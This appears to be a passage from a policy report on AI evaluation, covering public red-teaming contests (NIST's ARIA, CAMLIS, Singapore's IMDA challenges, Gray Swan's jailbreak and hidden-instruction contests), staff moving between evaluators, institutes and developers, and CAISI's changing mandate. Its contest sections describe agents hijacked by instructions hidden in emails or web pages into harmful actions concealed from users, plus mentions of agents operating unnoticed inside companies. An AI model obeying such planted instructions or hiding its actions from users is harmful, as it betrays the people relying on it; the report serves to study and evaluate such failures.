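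In 2024, NIST attempted something closer to a laboratory study with its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme, which tests AI applications using fixed prompts, ordinary users and red-teamers. NIST set the rules in its *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024), and Humane Intelligence helped deliver the red-teaming.

The first round ran online in September and October and was open to any adult living in the United States. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025), co-written by Humane Intelligence staff, reports that 457 people enrolled. In deliberately mild tasks, participants tried to get a television guide to reveal spoilers, a meal planner to ignore dietary restrictions and a travel adviser to invent facts. NIST used the spoilers as a substitute for private or dangerous information.

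The second round took place in person on 24–26 October at CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning and information security in Arlington, Virginia. Humane Intelligence drew the red team from the 30 highest scorers online. Working in two groups, they attacked four systems that the owners had volunteered, including one that generated video. They also judged how useful NIST's guidance on the risks of generative AI was for this kind of testing.

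*Red Teaming 2*, a participant's post on a Williams College website, describes meeting people from NIST, the federal cybersecurity agency and the White House science office at the event. The teams found 139 new ways to get past the systems' safeguards, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*.

The report on this second round never came out. In *unofficial publication* (2025), the same participant says the participants wrote it to document the vulnerabilities and how they had exploited them. The post only hints at why it wasn't released: "it was January 2025… draw your own conclusions". Donald Trump returned to the presidency that month.

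The fullest explanation comes from an August 2025 WIRED story based on unnamed sources, who said NIST had held back this report and several other AI documents for fear of clashing with the incoming administration. One source said publishing had already become very difficult under President Biden. The Decoder's summary of the WIRED story attributed NIST's decision to political pressure.

Nobody has publicly identified an official who ordered NIST to withhold the report. If the sources are right, no order was needed, because staff who expect trouble can simply not publish a report. That is harder to challenge than an order because there is no decision to appeal.

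Slow clearance does not convincingly explain why the report on the CAMLIS event is still missing more than two years later, although NIST did take until November 2025 to publish its report on the ARIA pilot. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes tests of seven applications from five organisations. NIST identified its example applications only by letters. In the calibrated annotations, NIST (2025) recorded rule violations in 49 of 267 judgements (18%) across all three kinds of testing. NIST followed this with a planning manual in September 2026, so ARIA continued after the change of government, and its findings about spoilers and recipes were still published.

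NIST may also have had an ordinary institutional reason to hold back the report, which assessed NIST's own guidance. There is no direct evidence that this affected the decision.

Humane Intelligence did not fill the gap. A year after the event, Kennedy and colleagues described its design in a short conference paper that gave no findings and called the partner "an undisclosed U.S. government partner". The organisers may have been bound by an agreement or wanted to keep a good relationship with the government. Humane Intelligence also lacked a secure income. According to its *Our History & Milestones*, its chief executive, Rumman Chowdhury, left in 2025 to form a public benefit corporation of the same name, and the nonprofit was raising money for future red-teaming events.

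The case is good evidence that an evaluator can recruit the testers, run the event and still lose control of the results. The evidence about motive is weaker because it rests on anonymous sources and timing. The pause in CAISI's reports in June 2026 makes the case harder to treat as isolated, since CAISI is part of NIST. A nonprofit could protect itself by agreeing with the agency in advance that it may publish alone if the agency has not published within, say, six months. That would still give the companies time to fix the faults.

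### Singapore's multilingual challenges

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) ran a challenge with the nonprofit Humane Intelligence in November and December 2024 and published the results. More than 350 people from nine countries looked for stereotypes in models' answers in English and regional languages, according to Singapore AISI's *IMDA's AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025). The full *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* includes the instructions for the red-teamers and the annotators who checked their work.

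IMDA named all four models: Claude 3.5, Llama 3.1, Cohere's Aya and SEA-LION, from Singapore's national AI programme. Campaign Asia's *Nearly 70% of bias incidents in AI LLMs occur in regional languages* reported that 86.1% of the biased answers came after only one prompt.

Both percentages are shares of the failures, so neither measures how often the models failed. For example, if participants had made 70% of their attempts in regional languages, finding 70% of the failures there would mean the models failed at the same rate in those languages as in English. The single-prompt figure is more informative because it means people could usually find bias without a long or elaborate attack.

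IMDA held another challenge in 2026, this time on whether AI applications leak data. More than 80 people from 14 Asian countries took part, with observers from the international network of state institutes, according to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026). Officials told GovInsider, in *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk*, that safeguards that look robust in English can fail when users switch to another language or slang. A test team in London or San Francisco could easily miss this weakness.

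### Gray Swan's 2025 contest with AISI

Gray Swan's contests are much larger and pay cash. In the one that ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025, almost 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts against 22 models, and about 62,000 (3.4%) succeeded. AISI was the main sponsor, helped calibrate the AI judge and decided appeals. CAISI's predecessor joined as a second judge.

The developers also contributed to the prizes. An early announcement, *Gray Swan AI's Biggest AI Jailbreaking Arena Yet!*, put the pool at more than $130,000, with OpenAI and AISI as backers. Gray Swan's later *Google DeepMind and Anthropic Join as Agent Red-Teaming Challenge Sponsors* put it at about $170,000, so the two new sponsors seem to have contributed up to $40,000 between them.

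The contest drew a lot of work for its $171,800 in prizes. In its 2024 bounty, AISI paid people £100 to £200 an hour to build tests. At the middle of that range, the prize money would pay for about 880 hours. If the contest's participants spent only five hours each, they worked nearly 10,000 hours in total.

In results that Gray Swan (2025) published in May, the most robust model was Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its reasoning mode, which attackers beat in 1.47% of attempts. The least robust was Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, at 6.49%. Every model failed on every task at least once.

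Seven of the 22 models stayed anonymous at their developers' request, and none of the seven was among the eight most robust. Google DeepMind and Amazon both had models in the contest, but neither company's name appears in the table, so their models must have been among the seven. Some of this secrecy may have been justified, because several models had not yet been released. Even so, a sponsor could fund a public contest and keep its own score private. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), the fuller paper by Gray Swan and AISI, names some of Google's Gemini models in its follow-up tests.

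For those tests, the researchers picked 4,700 successful attacks and tried them on 19 models. Most models broke nearly all the rules within 10 to 100 attempts. Gray Swan planned to keep the ranking based on these attacks private, so that developers could not prepare for known attacks. But its sponsoring developers received the full set of attacks from the contest. A sponsor that trained its next model on them could score better on this benchmark than an equally careful company that had not paid. Using new attacks in each contest reduces this advantage.

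### Hidden instructions, 2025–26

The later contest tested whether an agent would obey instructions hidden in something it read, such as an email or a web page. It was also harder to win, because the agent had to do something harmful and, in almost every scenario, give the user no sign of it in its final reply. For most scenarios, a program checked the action and an AI judge checked the reply.

The first round took place in late 2025. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report that 464 people competed for $40,000 and made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. Success rates against the 13 models, all named in the paper, ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

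Anthropic proposed the contest and commented on its design, and its models came out best, as they had in the spring. Despite Anthropic's involvement, there is little sign of favouritism. Gray Swan hid the models' names and shuffled them separately for each participant. The researchers later tried successful attacks on other models. Those that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time, while those that had beaten the weakest models rarely worked on Claude. The bottom of the ranking is less certain, because two other models did worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro in these follow-up tests.

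Gray Swan built the contest and wrote the paper, while the two government institutes commented on the scoring, the scenarios and the draft. Both institutes received all the data, but each developer got only the attacks on its own models and on models that anyone can download. CAISI says in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that it will use the data to improve its own security tests.

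Gray Swan has turned the contest into a series. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, lists five more rounds between early 2026 and August, and still names AISI and CAISI as partners. Three of these rounds took place in June, July and August, in or after the month when officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing. Gray Swan owns the platform and can publish without CAISI, whereas Humane Intelligence either could not or did not publish without its government partner in 2025.

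In November 2026 Gray Swan was also running a three-week contest with larger prizes, which tested agents set up the way companies deploy them. Reflection and other developers were sponsoring it. If developers become willing to pay for all such contests, governments will lose some influence over the contests, unless companies still want official judges.

### Who controlled the rules, the data and the names

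Contest organisers rarely make clear who legally owns the data, but it is usually possible to tell who received it.

| Contest | Who set the tasks and scoring | Who received the data | Models named in the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEF CON, 2023 | Humane Intelligence, with developers, the White House and civil society groups | Researchers first, then anyone through a shared online dataset | No |
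| NIST's ARIA pilot, 2024 | NIST | NIST | No |
| CAMLIS, 2024 | Humane Intelligence and its government partner | Unclear | No published report |
| Singapore, 2024 | IMDA and Humane Intelligence | IMDA, which is using it to develop new tests | All four |
| Gray Swan and AISI, 2025 | Gray Swan, with government judges | Sponsoring developers, and AISI for its research | 15 of 22 in the first results |
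| Hidden instructions, 2025 | Gray Swan, with advice from developers and both institutes | AISI and CAISI in full, developers in part, and a small sample for the public | All 13 |

Government involvement did not consistently affect how much organizers disclosed. Singapore named every model, while NIST named none and apparently left one report unpublished. Developers have a more consistent influence, because a contest on private models requires their consent. Gray Swan also works for some of the developers it ranks. An evaluator in its position can resist pressure more easily if it sets the rules for naming models before anyone sees the scores and applies them to sponsors too.

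### What contests measure well and badly

Contests are good at finding weaknesses that a small team would not think of. Kennedy and colleagues argue that developers' own testers are often too alike and tend to look for harms their employer has already listed. A contest brings in people who speak other languages and think in other ways. The CAMLIS participant, who has a doctorate in the humanities, was struck that developers now have to worry about people with that background breaking their models.

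These challenges are also good for comparing models on the same tasks, provided the scores use the same method. In the contest on hidden instructions, attackers succeeded in 3.2% of all attempts but in 12.8% of the attempts they submitted for judging. The 76% from DEF CON and the 3.4% from Gray Swan's 2025 contest measure different things, so the gap between them is not evidence that models became far safer.

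Contest results are a poor guide to how often attacks will succeed in real life. In the contest on hidden instructions, participants could see the whole conversation and knew which action to trigger, which a real attacker usually would not. Gray Swan asked developers to switch off their extra filters, and most of the models ran without their reasoning mode. These conditions probably made attacks easier. But each attack had to work in a single turn, whereas a real attacker might keep trying over several exchanges. Gray Swan also ran each attack only once, and some successful attacks failed when the researchers repeated them.

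Success rates are also a poor measure of severity. A model that reveals the end of a television series may still reliably refuse to give information about nerve agents, so NIST's spoiler task may not show whether a model would reveal dangerous secrets. No government would give 2,000 strangers the classified knowledge needed to test that directly. Expert teams can run such tests, and they can also measure how much skilled effort an attack takes, as AISI did when it compared models' safeguards.

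Experts are also better placed to find problems that do not begin with an attack. METR needed access to companies' internal records to judge whether an AI agent could operate unnoticed inside those companies, and chatting with a model would not have shown this. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) warns that treating red-teaming as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater". Government involvement in a contest could strengthen the impression that red-teaming is such a cure.

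A hospital that wants an agent to read referral letters could use the contest on hidden instructions to rule out the models that are easiest to hijack. The results would not predict how many patient records would leak, because that also depends on the hospital's own filters and staff. To estimate that, the hospital would need a few experts to attack the system it plans to use, perhaps starting with the contest attacks that worked on the most models. AISI and CAISI have the full set of attacks and could supply them to those experts.

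## Movement of staff between evaluators, institutes and developers

People who test frontier models often change jobs, and they have moved between developers, evaluators and governments in almost every direction. Those who move keep their skills and friendships, and sometimes shares in a former employer. The public record includes only moves that journalists, critics or employers have named, so it is incomplete and probably overrepresents senior people, whose moves make news.

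| Person | Earlier post | Later post | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jade Leung | OpenAI | AISI, where she became chief technology officer | October 2023 |
| Saffron Huang | Collective Intelligence Project, on loan to the Frontier AI Taskforce | Anthropic | After 2023 |
| Paul Christiano | Alignment Research Center | US AI Safety Institute | April 2024 |
| Elizabeth Kelly | Director of the US AI Safety Institute | Anthropic | 2025 |
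| Tom Cunningham | OpenAI | METR | 2025 |
| Conrad Stosz | Acting director of CAISI | Lead author of AEF-1, the evaluators' standard | By December 2025 |
| An unnamed employee | Anthropic | METR | By September 2026 |
| Paul Christiano | Formerly the US institute's head of safety | Board of the OpenAI Foundation | September 2026 |
| Michael Chen | METR | Adviser to California's emergency services office | Undated |

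### Paul Christiano's route

Christiano has worked for a developer, an evaluator and a government. At OpenAI he helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains language models on people's judgements of their answers. *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026) reports that he left in 2021 and then founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC) to study how to tell whether a model could threaten its makers. He joined the British Taskforce's advisory board in September 2023, when ARC's evaluation team, which later became METR, was one of the Taskforce's partners.

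In April 2024 he became head of safety at the US AI Safety Institute. *OpenAI新董事严厉警告* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, uses the institute's later name, CAISI. In March 2024, VentureBeat had reported, citing unnamed sources, that some NIST staff were threatening to resign over the appointment. They feared that his association with effective altruism would damage the institute's objectivity, so their complaint was more about his outlook than his former employer.

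The institute signed a testing agreement with OpenAI, Christiano's former employer, four months after he arrived, and tested the o1 model that December. He had left OpenAI a little over three years before he took the job. The journal PNAS looks back 48 months for competing interests, which would have included his time there, but federal ethics rules generally treat a former employer as a possible source of bias for only one year.

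On 9 September 2026 Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation and its Safety and Security Committee, which has the final say on whether OpenAI releases a new model. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, and said these numbers were his own beliefs rather than the output of a model. He also asked the world to judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

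His statement that OpenAI may be heading for catastrophe hardly suggests that he went easy on the company while in government because he hoped for a seat on its board, since people who want a company's favour rarely say such things publicly. But the committee's decisions will be better evidence than his statement, especially if it ever has to delay a profitable model.

### The American institute's other staff

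Elizabeth Kelly, the US institute's first director, came from the White House, where she worked on economic policy. She left the institute in February 2025, weeks after the change of administration, and within months joined Anthropic to lead its work on beneficial uses of AI. Anthropic was one of the two companies that signed testing agreements with the institute while she ran it. Her new job was not in testing, which makes it less likely that Anthropic hired her for inside knowledge of how the institute examined models, but the company still gained someone who knew the officials and how they worked.

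Conrad Stosz, who has served as an acting director of CAISI, moved into work on evaluation standards. He brought evaluators inside knowledge of government testing and helped write the conditions under which they should work.

ExecutiveGov's *NIST’s CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities* reports that on 19 December 2025 NIST appealed for software engineers, AI researchers, biologists and security experts to help CAISI with 17 tasks that the Trump administration had set. They could take a federal job, become guest researchers or collaborate through a nonprofit. CAISI has offices in Washington and San Francisco, so recruits from developers need not leave California.

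The last two routes let CAISI use experts it might not be able to hire on a federal salary, but they also leave people with divided loyalties. Suppose an evaluator lends CAISI a researcher for six months, and she learns that a developer's safeguards failed a private test. She returns to her old team as it is about to assess the same developer. She can't tell her colleagues what she learned, but she will still know it when they ask her where to look first. A written agreement could keep her off that assessment. Without one, CAISI has to rely on her discretion, and the developer may become more reluctant to show CAISI its models.

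State governments also recruit from evaluators. According to MATS's *Michael Chen*, Chen advised developers on their risk frameworks while at METR and helped review one developer's report on whether its agents might commit sabotage. He now advises California's emergency services office on serious AI incidents and on the risks of models that developers use internally. Few people outside the companies have experience reading such reports, so California gets an adviser it would otherwise need years to train. He may also have to judge frameworks that he helped developers write.

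### Britain's recruits

In its first 11 weeks, Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce hired people from the developers DeepMind and Microsoft, the nonprofits Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, an academic group at Berkeley. It measured its progress by its researchers' combined years of experience "at the frontier of AI", which had passed 50. That measure favours people from developers, because few other employers had frontier models to work on. Experience auditing banks or inspecting reactors would not have counted, though specialists in either field might have known more about examining a reluctant company.

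Some of the early recruits kept ties to universities. Yarin Gal became research director while remaining an associate professor at Oxford, and David Krueger of Cambridge helped to plan the research programme. Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had been the department's only frontier AI researcher, paused his doctorate to join. Officials with a university post have a job to go back to, so they have less need to stay on good terms with companies that might hire them, but they also have to split their time.

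By May 2024, Gal, Geoffrey Irving and Chris Summerfield were research directors at the AI Security Institute and Jade Leung was its chief technology officer, according to its *Fourth progress report* (2024). Irving had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Leung had come from OpenAI. Both therefore knew from experience how developers train and test models, and presumably still had friends at those companies.

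The same report announced an office in San Francisco, to "tap global talent", and a partnership with Canada that would allow staff to move between the two countries' institutes on secondment. The secondments could reduce staff turnover, since a researcher on loan to Ottawa still works for a government and will probably return to London. Turnover could rise among staff who move to San Francisco, where they will live near the developers' offices and meet their recruiters.

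Secondments can also lead to jobs at developers. Saffron Huang, for example, later joined Anthropic to research AI's effects on society, but one case can't show how often this happens. A yearly count of the technical staff who leave AISI, broken down by whether they join developers, evaluators, universities or other employers, would show whether Britain is training people for the companies it tests.

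### What the law asks of officials

American law has different rules for an official's past job, job search and next job. A CAISI scientist might, for example, test an OpenAI model in March, begin job talks with the company in June and start work there in September.

In March the government tester can run the test if she has no financial interest in OpenAI and did not work there in the past year. Once she begins job talks with OpenAI in June, a criminal statute generally requires her to step aside from any official matter that would affect the company's finances. She can take the job in September, but another statute permanently bars her from representing OpenAI to the government on the specific test or agreement she worked on. Senior officials also can't lobby their old agency for a year. She can still tell OpenAI's staff what usually worries government testers, as long as she doesn't reveal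 confidential information, and they can contact the government themselves.

The law's biggest gap is in March. If she already hopes for an offer, she has a reason to be gentle before there are any talks to report, and the law can do little about a private hope. It also doesn't stop a former official from joining a developer's board, and some of these limits may not apply to a guest researcher who never becomes a federal employee.

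Berkeley Lab's *Conflict of Interest in Research* (2025) requires employees who negotiate, approve or carry out a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) to disclose any financial interest in an outside organization with a stake in the agreement. The laboratory also restricts the role of employees who know that a near relative has a significant interest. Berkeley Lab is a federal research laboratory separate from NIST, so its policy does not bind CAISI, but it is a useful model for agreements like the one between CAISI and OpenMined because it covers the officials who choose the partner as well as the scientists who do the work.

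In Britain, the Taskforce said its appointments would follow DSIT's normal conflict-of-interest policy and that people who left would be subject to the standard business appointment rules. Under those rules, officials need permission to take certain outside jobs for up to two years after leaving, depending on their seniority. Their former department can make them wait before starting a job or forbid them to lobby.

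A waiting period protects some secrets better than others. An official's knowledge of a developer's unreleased model may be worthless after six months, because the company will have released the model or moved on, but her knowledge of how AISI designs its tests could stay useful for years. The British rules also don't remove the temptation to please a future employer while still in office, since officials can take the job once the waiting period ends.

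### What evaluators ask of their own staff

METR's conflict-of-interest policy depends on judgement and disclosure. METR promises to reduce conflicts where possible and to disclose the rest in its reports on companies. According to the policy, as quoted by Bak-Coleman, when a risk assessment involves a potential conflict, staff write down its full details and how the people concerned contributed to the assessment. They then ask whether publishing this would give a reasonable person outside METR "materially less trust in the assessment".

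Unlike a list of forbidden shareholdings, this test can cover friendships, marriages, old jobs and anything else that might worry a reader. Its weakness is that METR decides what the imaginary reader would think. People are bad at judging how their own friendships look to strangers, particularly if everyone around them has similar ones. The promise to disclose remaining conflicts also allows a person with a conflict to stay on the team.

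Apollo's rules are stricter but cover fewer conflicts of interest. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) bars anyone with a financial interest in a company from working on that company's evaluation. Apollo charges developers for its work, normally at the market rate, but it refuses fees that depend on the result and any separate grant or investment from a company it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Its published rules do not specifically cover friends or spouses, or define a financial interest. A job offer from the company seems to count as a financial interest, but Apollo does not state this explicitly.

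AEF-1's much narrower question about jobs is whether any of the evaluation staff "simultaneously work" for the developer or its direct competitors. Bak-Coleman found three cases in which the answer could truthfully be no but the reader would still want to know more.

- One of the evaluators in METR's autumn 2026 assessment of Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job.
- Tom Cunningham had recently left OpenAI when he contributed to METR's Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI among others. The report's AEF-1 checklist does not mention his old job.
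- Luke Hewitt had consulted for OpenAI on the risks of AI persuasion and contributed to the company's published account of GPT-4o. He later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o's behaviour in conversations about mental health.

The first case is the most serious. A CAISI employee in that position would ordinarily have had to leave the evaluation. METR disclosed the talks itself, and Bak-Coleman cites those disclosures. One team member may also have had little influence on the conclusions. But Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers had to rely more than usual on the judgement of a team that included someone with a personal reason to please the company.

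Cunningham's case is weaker evidence of leniency. WIRED reported in December 2025 that he had left OpenAI complaining that its economic research was turning into advocacy. A reader who knew this might worry that he would be too harsh. A line in the checklist about his previous employer would have let readers judge for themselves whether he was likely to be too lenient or too harsh.

Bak-Coleman also thinks the standard is weak on conflicts of interest involving family, friends and colleagues. He describes a hypothetical AI company employee who gives his shares to his sister, leaves, and uses money from the charity of the company's first investor to set up an organisation to assess the company. During the assessment, his sister offers him a job at four times his salary, with enough equity to replace what he gave up. Bak-Coleman says no specific question in the AEF-1 checklist would identify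 any of this, although the standard does contain a general duty to disclose relevant conflicts.

Medical bodies have dealt with such problems for longer. Bak-Coleman points out that the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology treat a tie to a competing manufacturer as relevant when they write guidelines. An expert with such a tie can join the discussion but can't vote on the recommendations it affects. Evaluators could easily adapt this rule. For example, a former OpenAI employee, whose experience is most useful for explaining how OpenAI's training records work, could do that for METR's team and leave the conclusions to others.

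### The September 2026 dispute over METR

METR's personal ties became a public issue in September 2026, after Dario Amodei named it as an example of an evaluator that developers should admit. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some White House officials and AI executives thought existing safety groups were too close to the leading companies. Critics objected that people at METR had links to effective altruism and to the developers METR might assess. Christiano, who had just joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, is married to one of the outsiders who led the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. An Anthropic employee had also recently left to work at METR.

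The most detailed criticism came from Gyges, who began with METR's admission that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. METR also worked from Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some developers' staff. Gyges compared this with accountancy, where an auditor who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally count as conflicted. The auditor's managers would also count as conflicted if they had such ties, because they control the auditor's career.

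Gyges then traces financial and personal ties to effective altruism. The main donors to Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, have invested in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving funded ARC, and several prominent METR employees previously held senior roles at Coefficient Giving. Holden Karnofsky, Coefficient Giving's former chief executive, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. METR has also received $10 million from a RAND programme that Coefficient Giving funded. Gyges suspects that Coefficient Giving expected the money to reach METR, but acknowledges having no proof.

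METR told Curi that it takes no funding from frontier labs and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. The funding is relevant to the general charge of dependence but not to the marriage. The timing does answer the charge that an investigator was examining a company their spouse helped to govern, though less completely if OpenAI was already discussing the seat with Christiano during the investigation. Nothing in Curi's report suggests that it was.

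The timing can't settle the matter for later work. In November, OpenAI announced plans for two more METR assessments, and Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI as saying that METR would set its own priorities for the first. By then, Christiano was on the committee that oversees OpenAI's safety. If the same investigator worked on either assessment, a reasonable reader would want to know, and METR would do better to choose someone else.

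Companies and safety officials told Curi that AI research has always been a small, close-knit field and that developers' former employees are well suited to evaluating models. Both points are true, and they explain why ties are common without implying bad faith. But they are a poor reason to let someone assess a company they have close ties to. METR's website lists 25 technical staff. If six of them had close ties to Anthropic and another six to OpenAI, METR could keep each group away from the company it is close to and still have 19 people for either assessment, more than three times the size of its present team at Anthropic.

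Recusal works less well when an organization's leaders have the ties, because a junior researcher with no friends at Anthropic may still hesitate to write something that will embarrass her director's friends there. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts and publish the results. This is sensible even if one finds the rest of the attack overheated, because it would replace METR's guess about what a reasonable outsider would think with an outsider's opinion.

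Evaluators with fewer personal ties have other drawbacks. Curi mentions Booz Allen, which already assesses AI systems for clients, and Elon Musk's suggestion that American and Chinese labs review each other's models. Booz Allen's staff are less likely to know Anthropic's researchers socially, but the company is a large government contractor with its own customers to please. Rival labs have the skill and a strong motive to look hard for faults, but also to exaggerate them, and no company would want to show its unreleased work to a competitor.

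### Does the prospect of a job make people lenient?

No one has measured whether the prospect of a job with a developer influences AI evaluators' work, but economists have studied similar effects among government officials in other fields, with mixed results. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that American patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them. Ed deHaan and colleagues found mostly the opposite among lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Those who later left for law firms tended to have pursued their cases more aggressively, perhaps because winning hard cases showed off their skill.

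The difference may depend partly on how visible the work is. Few people besides the company that benefits notice a generous patent decision, while possible employers can see when a lawyer wins a large case. An evaluator who publishes a clever attack on a developer's monitors is in a similar position to the lawyer, since the developer may want to hire whoever found the weakness. An official whose tests remain private is more like the patent examiner. If so, the pause in CAISI's publications may have made the prospect of a developer's job more corrupting, by removing the public reward for a harsh and accurate report. This is only an analogy, but an institute could test it by having a second team, with no job prospects at the developer, grade the same evidence.

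Some leniency by evaluators has little to do with their staff's careers. In its Frontier Risk Report, METR tried to avoid inviting obvious comparisons between the four companies on capabilities or safety. An evaluator that wants companies to keep taking part has a reason to avoid such comparisons even if none of its staff plan to leave.

A developer can also offer to buy an entire evaluator. Mowshowitz relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of its new embedded assessors, for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down. Refusing that much money is good evidence that Goodfire's owners value their independence. But an assessor that knows the developer it assesses might pay billions for it has more at stake than any single researcher in job talks, and the usual questions about staff would not reveal this.

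### Skill, trust and pay

Staff movement also has benefits that are hard to get through contracts. Someone who has worked on a training run knows which records a company keeps and which of its explanations are implausible. Shared experience also makes it easier to agree on methods, but it can give evaluators and officials the same blind spots.

Trust is a less clear benefit. Developers' staff may speak more openly to a former colleague than to a stranger, but the evaluator may be unable to use what they say. Under Apollo's agreement with OpenAI, Apollo can publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo can report that OpenAI refused to confirm something. A contact inside the company can therefore tell an evaluator where to look, but the evaluator still needs documents or tests to support the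 finding.

Pay probably decides many of these moves. METR's *Careers* page advertises base salaries "competitive with top AI labs", which its donors make possible and a civil service would find hard to match. But this covers only base pay. An evaluator earning $300,000 a year at METR would double her pay if a developer matched her salary and added $1.2 million in shares over four years. METR has no shares to give her, and it could not sensibly let her hold a developer's. Anthropic itself says that independent evaluators should not own equity in the company they evaluate.

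A public institute loses more from departures than it saves in salaries. If AISI lost 20 of about 100 technical staff in a year, and each replacement took six months to become fully useful, it would lose ten person-years of work, a tenth of its technical capacity for the year. The developers that hired the leavers would gain people who know AISI's approach to testing, which could help them improve their own tests and prepare for AISI's.

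A long ban on joining developers would reduce the second danger but make recruitment harder, because many good candidates would refuse a job that shut them out of the best-paid part of their field. Paid leave before staff join a developer is a better compromise. At a salary of $300,000, six months of leave would cost $150,000 per person. METR could afford that for the few people who leave in a typical year. A government institute would have to persuade its finance ministry to pay experts while they aren't working, but that may be better than having them examine a company they are about to join.

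## What happens to evaluators when government priorities change

An evaluator that works closely with a government relies on the next ministers wanting the same work. Since the start of 2025, the American and British governments have each renamed their institute and narrowed what it does, so their records show how dependable such a partner is. CAISI, the American institute, still tests models but has lost much of its influence and its freedom to publish, while AISI, the British one, has lost little. Most of the evaluators that work with them have fared well, mainly because they never depended on either institute for much.

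### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

President Trump revoked Joe Biden's main AI order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. A month later, Fortune (2025) discussed whether job cuts would severely weaken the US AI Safety Institute, and noted that Howard Lutnick, the new commerce secretary, had praised NIST and its AI work at his confirmation hearing.

Lutnick kept the institute but changed its purpose. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. CAISI would be industry's main government contact for testing. It would compare American AI with rival countries' AI, look for back doors in foreign models, and resist foreign regulation of American technology. It would also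 lead unclassified evaluations of national security risks, focusing on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

The mandate provided for voluntary agreements with evaluators as well as developers, so METR and Apollo could still work with CAISI. But the statement's examples of risks did not include loss of control or deceptive models, which METR and Apollo mainly study.

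People disagreed about how much had changed. Carvao (2025) saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and competition. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, described the same announcement as "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". MacKenzie's reading fit events well for about a year, until larger changes came in 2026. During that year, CAISI continued testing unreleased models, renewed its agreements with developers and signed new ones.

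*America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, gave CAISI more to do. It called for the government to be "at the forefront" of evaluating national security risks in frontier models. CAISI was to do this with the developers, and to help add AI to the standards that cybersecurity teams use when responding to incidents, as Cybersecurity Dive reported. The plan also had NIST check whether Chinese models follow Communist Party directives, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. In all, CAISI counted 17 tasks for itself. These tasks gave it political protection, since an agency carrying out the president's plan is harder to close, but they also tied its work to competition with China.

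### The consortium

METR and Apollo had also joined the AI Safety Institute Consortium, which NIST set up in 2023 to support "safe and trustworthy AI". In May 2026 NIST renamed it the NIST AI Consortium and widened its goals to include promoting the use of American AI. Several of its six current task groups suit evaluators, including those on evaluation methods and draft testing standards and a revived group on chemical and biological security. Another works with IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research arm, on flaws that make language models unreliable for intelligence analysis. No group has loss of control as its named subject.

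Existing members had to sign an amendment accepting the changes. NIST's member list, updated on 20 October 2026, has about 190 names, down from more than 280 at the start. METR, Apollo, Redwood, RAND, FAR.AI, SaferAI and Irregular are still on it. Some of the missing organisations may have objected to the new goals, but others may not have got round to signing.

### The June 2026 order

Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, moved the most important government testing away from CAISI. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), put the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, in charge of the classified cyber tests and the voluntary framework for early access.

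The three had to consult NIST on this work, but NIST is not among the bodies that the NSA's director must consult before designating a covered frontier model. The order never mentions CAISI or independent evaluators. Its closest reference to either is a provision for sharing assessments with "AI developers and researchers as appropriate".

CAISI was weakened without a change to its mandate. It still leads the government's unclassified evaluations, but the order attaches consequences to a classified evaluation. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*, reports suggested that some officials wanted the traditional security agencies in charge. Gizmodo, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that other officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

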